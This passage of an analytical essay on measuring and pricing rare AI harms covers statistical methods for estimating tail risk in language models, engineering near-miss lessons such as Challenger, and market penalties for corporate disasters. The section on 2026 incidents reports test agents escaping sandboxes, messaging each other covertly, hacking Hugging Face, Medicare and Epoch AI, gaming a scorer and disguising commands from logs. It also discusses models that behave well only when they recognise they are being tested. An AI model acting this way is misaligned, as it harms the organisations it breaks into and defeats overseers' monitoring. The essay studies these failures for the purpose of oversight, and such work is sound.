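(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

The weights cancel the effect of the alteration, so the estimate is right on average, provided that the altered model can produce every answer the original can. But any single estimate may be far off. Harmful answers stay rare if the altered model differs too little from the original, while too large a difference gives a few answers very large weights and makes the estimate vary widely between samples. Angell and colleagues therefore tried many degrees of alteration on a tenth of the requests and chose the one they expected to give the steadiest estimates.

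The method was tested on the five models and 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier. The models are two versions of Llama and one each of Qwen, Phi and Olmo, with between one billion and about 14 billion parameters. The benchmark was the 10,000 ordinary answers each model gave per request, more than 15 million in all. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with the benchmark. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two faults that need no malicious user, sycophancy and making things up, and it saved the most answers when the fault was rare.

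The benchmark could check the estimates only for requests that produced at least one harmful answer among 10,000 ordinary answers. By the rule of three, a request that produced none could still have a harm rate of up to 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling gave some requests far lower probabilities, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and no one has sampled enough answers to check that figure.

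Small changes in wording also affected the results. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, a rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, a factor of 300 million. A developer that measured only the original wording would think the request almost perfectly safe.

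Developers therefore need estimates for many requests, and Angell and colleagues show how to combine them. If a fraction F of requests have a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 5,000 new requests are 99% likely to include at least one that does. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they forecast from about 2,300 requests to about 5,400, which hardly tests whether the method works at the scale of a popular chatbot.

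### Estimates that do not need a bad example

Importance sampling works only if it finds some failures. Wu and Hilton describe a program for which that is infeasible. It outputs a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse, so no one could find an input that produces a chosen code. But someone who understands how the program works can estimate, without an example, the chance that a random input produces that code by treating the codes as random numbers.

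Wu and Hilton were at the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to do the same for AI models. They tested language models with only one, two and four layers, and defined a failure as the model choosing one particular word fragment. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to learn the true probabilities, and selected failures with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

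Two of the methods searched for inputs that would cause the failure and reweighted what they found, a form of importance sampling. The other two fitted a pattern to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the extreme values that would produce the failure. The more successful of these split each set of internal numbers into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Both kinds did better than ordinary sampling, although one method was barely better, and importance sampling did best.

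The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the center's reasons for continuing anyway. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No search would find such an input, but the researchers could easily measure each feature. If they found that the features tended to occur together, they would know the danger was much greater.

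This has the same weakness as the separately written aircraft programs. The center gives an example of a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no fact about its input twice and checks whether the answers agree. They always do. But a method that examines one layer at a time, and cannot follow the complicated calculation, treats the answers as separate coin tosses and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. If agreement triggered a catastrophe, the true probability would be 100%, twice the estimate. If the catastrophe required 20 such checks to pass, the estimate would fall to about one in a million, while the true probability would still be 100%.

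The Alignment Research Center has since set itself a more modest target, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. It wants a method that uses a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. It expects such a method to do much better than sampling when the network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do.

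So far, estimating probabilities from a network's weights instead of by sampling has succeeded on untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested this on simple networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. The best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they often took longer to run because the code was not optimized. For rare events, the estimate was sometimes within 30% of the true probability even when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with similar computation. However, the method relies on the weights being random and does not track the patterns that training creates. The center considers extending it to trained networks much harder.

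In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied trained models with the same set-up as Wu and Hilton. They confirmed that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest failures, because it finds no bad input. Their method breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, is equivalent to nine one-in-ten events, each conditional on the one before. The method finds internal states that get, say, a tenth of the way towards the failure, searches from those for states that get further, and multiplies the fractions that succeed at each stage.

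This method was usually the most accurate when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the artificial-pairing method could do better, because it tended to exaggerate the risk. An engineer checking for a catastrophe might well prefer that exaggeration, but an insurer that used the method to set premiums might charge so much that no one would buy cover. The experiments used tiny models and single word fragments, and the failures were no rarer than one in a billion.

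### How far the estimates can go

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets of queries at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting a year's traffic of about a trillion queries from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a billion. They think this would need only slightly more extrapolation on their chart, because its scale is logarithmic. But the line depends on only ten points, and a small error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate the further the line is extended.

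Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 10^−11, and two lines fit the ten points about equally well. On one line the exponent shrinks by 5% with each tenfold increase in queries, and on the other by 12%. For 100,000 queries, the lines predict highest probabilities of 10^−9.9 and 10^−8.5, about 25 times apart. For a trillion queries, they predict 10^−6.9 and 10^−3.5, more than 2,000 times apart. A developer that used the first line could wrongly conclude that its model was safe if the second was right.

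The extrapolation also assumes that the most dangerous queries after release will be the same general kind as the most dangerous ones in the test, only worse. That seems reasonable for requests about one chemical, but much less so for the electricity agent that fails only when two grids go down together, because no query in the test may resemble that situation. Neither method can give a probability for a disaster that no one thought to describe, because both Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues start by specifying a harmful output or training a judge to recognise one.

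Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when people start to use a model differently. They suggest that developers keep updating the forecast from live traffic after release, which would catch gradual changes but not a sudden one. The rewording experiment on Phi-4 shows that even a slight change in how people phrase a request can matter a great deal.

Attackers are even harder to account for because they deliberately look for the worst input. If a request draws a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, an ordinary user who sends it once will almost certainly get a refusal, but an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the attacker then publishes the wording, thousands of other people can use it. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not adapt their queries to the model's replies,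 but real attackers do. An estimate based on how often a dangerous input arises by chance will not apply once someone has found that input.

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would cause harm whenever it had a real opportunity, but mistakes only one test query in a million for real use. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Extrapolating from the ten most dangerous queries would not help, because the model would have recognised all ten as tests. The forecast probability of harm could be close to zero even if the model would cause harm on its first day of real use.

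The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimating tail risk can reveal a model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. The kind of harm it would cause is complicated, so a well-intentioned model should almost never cause it by accident. A model waiting for an opportunity would have a much higher probability of causing it, even if that probability was still tiny in tests, and a sensitive enough estimator could detect the difference. The center admits that this would fail if the model were waiting for an event that the testers did not know about and could not imitate, or if it knew of a harmful action that the judge had no chance of recognising.

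Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only the probability of a harmful output, and a price depends on the probability of a loss. A dangerous answer leads to a poisoning only if someone believes it, obtains the materials and carries out the plan without being stopped. The expected loss is a hundred times as large if one dangerous answer in a thousand leads to a disaster as it is if one in 100,000 does. Developers have no more data on this step than on the disaster itself, so they would have to rely on expert judgement, and experts can differ as widely as NASA's engineers and managers did over the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. An insurer would have to include the same guess in its pricing model.

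## Whether small failures warn of large ones

A developer that cannot calculate the probability of a disaster may still be warned of it if smaller failures with the same cause happen first. Safety engineers have long relied on such warnings. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 similar accidents that hurt nobody. If AI failures followed a similar pattern, the rarity of disasters would matter much less, because a company could learn from the more common harmless failures.

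### Challenger

NASA had seen smaller failures before it lost the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets against burning gas, and the designers expected that the gas would never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers took the boosters apart and found that gas had eroded a ring. They found more damage after later flights, and once, in 1985, gas burned through a main ring and reached the backup behind it. On the cold morning of Challenger's launch, both rings in one joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

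The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, there is a 79% chance that 24 flights will all succeed. Over the whole programme, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or 1 in 68.

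The space shuttle's damaged O-rings were much better evidence of danger than its safe landings, but NASA misread them. After one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and managers took this to mean that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that nobody understood the joint.

The rings could also have warned NASA about the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The engineers had trouble proving their case because the discussion centred on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission later looked at every flight and found damaged rings on all four launches with joints at 63°F or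 colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), used only data from before the launch and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the forecast temperature.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each time the O-rings that sealed the booster joints came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it, and judged the next case against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In 1985 NASA imposed a formal bar on launches because of the rings, but waived it for each flight. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing. Foam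 had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed, a cloud of vapour caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, although accidents killed three workers there that year. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for a sign that its equipment was under control.

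Most injuries in a refinery come from falls, cuts and strained backs. A company can prevent many of them with handrails, gloves and training, but these measures won't repair a broken level gauge. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same part of the plant at least eight times in the previous decade, which was a much more useful warning.

On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean, which owned the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, were visiting the rig partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work. That evening the well blew out. The accident killed 11 people, caused a huge oil spill and, for a time, cut BP's share price by about half. Four months earlier, a crew on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had nearly lost control of a well in much the same way. Transocean prepared a presentation on the lessons, but according to the presidential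 commission on the spill, the Deepwater Horizon crew never received it.

### When a near miss is informative

Suppose that an accident happens only if an alarm, a valve and an operator all fail during the same operation, and that each fails independently once in 100 operations. On average, all three will fail together once in a million operations, and exactly two will fail together about 300 times. A plant that performs 10,000 operations a year would therefore average one disaster a century and about three near misses a year. If it used these near misses to halve the failure rate of each safeguard, it would cut the risk of disaster to an eighth.

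When a safety system fails at a nuclear reactor, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. This lets the commission learn about meltdowns from smaller failures.

The sum works only because the near misses and the disaster have the same causes. If a cracked tank could also make the plant explode, eliminating the near misses would not reduce that risk. The sum also requires the safeguards to fail independently, and they may not do so here any more than the separately written aircraft programs did.

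### How people learn from rare events

A good warning can also fail because people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, and 36% of the people who were told the odds took it. Among people who had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons and watching sample results, 72% took it.

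Those people typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven or eight times has nearly a 50% chance of never seeing the large loss, in which case the button seems to have no downside. People also gave more weight to their most recent results. An engineer who has watched a system run safely for a year is in a similar position, and a rough written estimate of the risk might influence her more than her own experience.

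Near misses can make people more willing to take risks. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft to keep to schedule. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it succeeded only because luck kept a fault from ruining it. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but people rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure. In a related experiment, people who had heard about lucky escapes were more willing to drive a Mars rover through a storm, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

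Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported in 2012 that people became more cautious after a near miss when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when they thought of it as a disaster that their defences had prevented.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found a way to leave one another messages in an internal software store, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning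 and collaboration*, 2026). Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the attackers already had the answers to their test questions and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They expected it to check their methods too, though OpenAI's version did not.

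Three weeks before that attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents the government released in November indicate that the agent had been researching medical spending and had failed to get what it was looking for from another health agency (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

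Anthropic's incidents began earlier still, in April. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Meta has disclosed a similar escape during testing. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), apparently about the same tests, names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

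On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim.

A month later, a research company called Trajectory Labs told agents to find the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, which owns the real problems. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) relays the companies' accounts. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this.

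| Incident | Where it happened | Who noticed | How long it took | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Testing, after similar behaviour in training | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI traced it to its own agents after 9 days, and 8 weeks after staff saw early signs | Stricter isolation, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning |
| Medicare portal, June | Testing | OpenAI, in old logs | Up to 54 days, and 29 more to tell Australia | OpenAI promised to notify victims at once |
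| Three organisations, from April | Testing with an outside partner | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and planned closer monitoring |
| UK institute's 10 runs of 122 | Testing | The institute | – | – |
| Outside chatbot, September | Training | OpenAI | Minutes | OpenAI paused training and blocked internet access |
| Epoch AI's website, October | Another company's experiment | Epoch AI | While it was happening | Trajectory Labs moved the agents to a copy of the site, but some found the real one again |

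None of these incidents happened in customers' use, and customers' ratings and complaints played no part in finding them.

The victims were not much more reliable at giving warning. Hugging Face and Epoch AI, which both build technology for AI researchers, noticed the intruders themselves, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had sent that email to a public address for security tips, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

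Developers therefore have to look for these failures, and a small sample may miss them. Anthropic found its six runs by reviewing 141,006. Reading 1,000 random transcripts would have given it about a 4% chance of finding one or more.

### What the incidents had in common

Several of the failures look like the same failure at different scales. In the Medicare, Hugging Face and Epoch incidents, agents that could not complete a task by permitted means turned to other means. The cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that during earlier training, agents whose tools were missing or broken had increasingly probed the computers they were running on, and had sometimes earned rewards for the results.

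If one habit lies behind many failures, developers have an easier problem than they would with the invented system and its 1,200 unrelated dangerous combinations. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible may prevent several kinds of failure at once, including some that nobody has seen. OpenAI has begun training its models to do this. The Epoch incident suggests that the habit isn't limited to OpenAI's models, although Trajectory Labs had deliberately encouraged it.

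Tests can also expose a failure too rare to find in customers' use. OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the safeguards in its products. When it later gave the models ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Suppose an agent does this in one test run in 100 without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them. To be 95% sure of seeing the failure at least once, a developer would need about 300 runs without safeguards and about 30,000 with them. A catastrophe that is very rare with safeguards may be fairly common in tests without them, provided that the safeguards suppress the failure that would cause it.

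Anthropic thinks its own incidents were closer to an operational mistake than to a fault in the models' aims, so they would mainly be a warning about badly sealed tests. But Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected its target was real but persuaded itself otherwise, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful pattern but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

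No one has reported losses anywhere near $100 million from any of these incidents, so using them to predict a catastrophe means extrapolating. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, feels that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that depends on her expectation that capabilities will keep growing very quickly.

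Cotra has firmer evidence for her worry about future warnings. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their commands. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but the same trick could deceive a person reading the logs. Cotra doubts that the next group of agents will leave such a clear trail. If agents learned to hide small failures, near misses would disappear from the record but the danger would remain. Anthropic's models also help to build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's share prospectus acknowledges that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect.

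### Whether the warnings moved the developers

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software store. OpenAI repaired it, accidentally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July. OpenAI's logs also recorded the Medicare breach, another warning, but nobody had read those entries.

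As with the O-rings, the early signs had the same cause as the accident. The people handling the outage did not know about the messages between agents, so they fixed a software fault. OpenAI has since concluded that it should have acted sooner on some of the signals. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

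OpenAI's reaction after the attack was much stronger. It locked away the model mainly responsible, moved staff to security work, and held back its largest planned training run. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and halted some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic's search, which began two days later.

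The developers chose to make these pauses, which cost money and took time. But OpenAI carried on in May and June, when only its staff knew that agents were escaping, and stopped after an outside company announced a break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Publicity may not explain the whole difference, because by late July OpenAI also knew far more than it had in June and was worried about the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra.

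The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up a launch over failures that had not yet harmed a customer. According to press reports, its revenue was still growing, so customers were not forcing the decision. Inc. Russia (2026) mentions a possible delay to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the incidents were related to it.

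The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the attack. The agent that contacted an outside chatbot escaped about three weeks later. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, tightened its defences and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the new flaws they found.

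OpenAI seems to be noticing incidents faster, but stopping them is harder. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach but told New South Wales about a later one within 48 hours. After the July attack, OpenAI told its staff to halt any activity behind a very serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If California is right about the September run, it continued for four times that long, though OpenAI may not have put that alert in the most serious class.

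Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its old records. Like NASA's engineers, the people reading the results must decide which small failures are of the same kind as a disaster. The volume of alerts will not make that easier, and the readers may grow used to seeing small failures.

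Outsiders could check those judgements if developers let them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period left out the weeks in May and June when the first signs appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much more, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models itself. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired every such flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four outside groups access to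 unreleased models and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

Customers and investors know even less. OpenAI has privately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those cases public. If the figures are right, about two-thirds of these near misses may not have affected OpenAI's reputation. Fear of lawsuits may give companies a reason to keep such cases quiet.

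## Whether markets punish a disaster in proportion to the harm

Even when a failure becomes public, a company's fear for its reputation will make it careful enough only if the punishment grows with the harm. If every accident lost the company the same amount of business, it would have no extra reason to prevent the worst ones, just as it has no extra reason to prevent harm beyond the point of bankruptcy.

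Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, sets out the problem for an airline. Let S be the chance that a flight does not crash, e(S) the amount the airline spends per flight to reach that level of safety, and D the amount a crash costs the airline. The expected cost per flight is then:

e(S) + (1 − S)D

An airline's safety spending plus its expected losses from crashes is lowest when preventing one more crash, on average, would cost D, the airline's own loss from a crash. D includes the lost aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and the passengers who stay away afterwards, but not harm that the airline doesn't pay for. If a crash does twice as much harm as D, the airline stops adding precautions when the next one would still be worth about twice its cost to society. Passengers could push the airline to spend more on safety if they would pay more to fly with a safer airline.

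### Measuring the punishment

Economists estimate D from share prices, using a method called an event study. They take several months of prices from before the accident and fit a line that relates the company's daily return, R, to the return on the whole market, Rₘ:

R = α + βRₘ + ε

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, α is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and ε is the rest of the share's return. After the accident, the abnormal return is the actual return minus (α + βRₘ). If α is zero, β is 1.2, the market falls 1% and the share falls 5%, then the market accounts for 1.2 points of the fall and the abnormal return is −3.8%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $1.9 billion.

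This loss includes every cost investors expect from the accident. To isolate the reputational loss, researchers subtract uninsured direct costs, such as repairs, fines and damages. If those come to $1.4 billion, the other $500 million is profit investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will treat it less favourably. The estimate is rough because researchers use the fines that courts eventually imposed, whereas investors had to guess them on the day, and because the remainder may include the cost of stricter regulation.

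Share prices also move for many other reasons. A share that typically moves 2% a day on unrelated news will move about 2.8% over two days, which would easily hide a loss of 1.3%. Averaging over 64 accidents reduces that noise to about 0.35%. Event studies therefore measure the average accident much better than any single one, but there are few disasters to average.

### When the victims are customers

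Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 67 American crashes between 1960 and 1985. They found that crashes before the government deregulated the airlines in 1978 reduced demand little or not at all, and they found only weak signs that later crashes reduced it. Yet reputation ought to work well in air travel, because the dead are mostly customers, crashes make the news, and passengers can often choose another airline.

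Airline shareholders lost money after crashes, but not much. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage report that an airline's stock value fell by $4.5 million on average, and they put the temporary loss of revenue at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. Each death or serious injury reduced an airline's value by only about $38,000 in 1985 dollars, so a crash that killed 100 people would have cost shareholders an extra $3.8 million. Insurers paid most of the compensation. Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded that the loss to shareholders was quite small relative to the total social cost.

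In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell when pilot error had caused a crash, but barely moved when the airline was not at fault. They traced part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and attributed the rest to a damaged brand. Investors can evidently tell carelessness from bad luck, at least where crash investigators are good at finding causes. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein agree that airline shares can move sharply after an accident, but they attribute this to short-term trading and think it gives airlines no direct reason to become safer.

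Savage explains why customers don't punish airlines more after a crash. Passengers cannot see whether an airline is safer than average, so they won't pay extra for it, and rival airlines of the same type end up with safety records that statisticians usually can't tell apart. A crash therefore gives passengers little evidence about whether another airline would be safer.

The evidence on product recalls is divided. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders of drug and car companies lost far more than it cost to repair or destroy the faulty products, and that competitors lost value too. But George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems with the sample, and found little evidence that they had hurt shareholders of the manufacturers or their competitors. The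 remaining evidence from the 1985 study comes from drug recalls, which were much less numerous.

### When the victims are outsiders

Pollution mostly harms people who never dealt with the company. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the market's reaction to environmental violations with the legal penalties that followed. It covered 478 violations by American-listed companies between 1980 and 2000, with penalty figures for 148 of them. According to Mirova's summary of the paper for investors, shares lost 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. The summary gives an average of $13.2 million for fines or damages awards and $93.6 million for cleaning up or complying with the law.

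Legal penalties were large enough to account for nearly all of the fall. When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained that could be due to reputation, and that share was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier work by the same group attributed more than 90% of the cost of committing fraud to lost reputation. Fraud usually cheats customers, suppliers or investors, who can refuse to deal with the company again, whereas a family living downstream of a factory has no business to withdraw.

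Share losses followed the size of the eventual fine or damages award, not the type of harm or the cost of cleaning it up. Fines themselves may follow the harm only loosely. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the variation in penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 study with the same result, and in more recent cases found smaller share price falls and, again, no significant reputational loss. Average penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value.

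Explosions at chemical plants give a more encouraging result. In *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010) used press reports from 1990 to 2005 to identify 64 explosions at plants and refineries belonging to 38 listed companies. On average, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value, or about $306 million, over two days. Share prices fell relative to the market after about three-quarters of the accidents, but only ten of those falls were clearly distinguishable from ordinary price movements.

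Shareholders lost more after worse accidents. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of about $1 billion, though the true figure for a release could plausibly be anywhere from $190 million to $1.8 billion. Companies that had already had several accidents lost more, which suggests that investors learn from earlier failures they know about.

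The $164 million is about 4,000 times the figure for air crashes, but investors are very unlikely to care 4,000 times as much about a refinery worker as about a passenger. Oil and chemical companies are much bigger than the airlines of the 1960s and 1970s, and a high number of casualties also suggests that the company has lost an expensive plant and will face an angry regulator. Six months after the accident, casualties no longer made a measurable difference to the loss, but a toxic release was still costing shareholders an extra 12%. Pollution brings years of lawsuits and clean-up, so this is roughly what one would expect if investors were pricing in legal liability.

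Capelle-Blancard and Laguna conclude that shareholders' losses are proportional to the social cost of the accident. But the average explosion in their sample killed or seriously injured 2.6 people, and the proportion cannot hold for a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,700 people. At the study's estimate of $164 million per casualty, shareholders should have lost more than $600 billion, but the company was worth only $3.5 billion. It lost about $1 billion of that in the first month, or roughly $270,000 for each person killed.

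### BP, Boeing and CrowdStrike

Three large companies have since had accidents that cost their shareholders tens of billions of dollars.

| | BP, Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Boeing, 737 MAX, 2018–19 | CrowdStrike, faulty update, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | 11 workers killed; oil spread along the Gulf coast | 346 people killed in two crashes | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed |
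| Fall in the shares | About half in ten weeks, or roughly $100 billion | About 11% in two trading days after the second crash, or roughly $27 billion | 36% in two weeks, or roughly $30 billion |
| Recovery | Still about 30% down at the end of 2010 | Still about 23% down at the end of 2019 | Back to the old price in about four months |
| Customers | US petrol stations lost about 4% of sales in the first month | Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders, but more than 4,000 remained | The company reported keeping about 97% of subscription revenue |

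These price changes aren't adjusted for movements in the wider market, but all three companies' shares fell much further than the market did.

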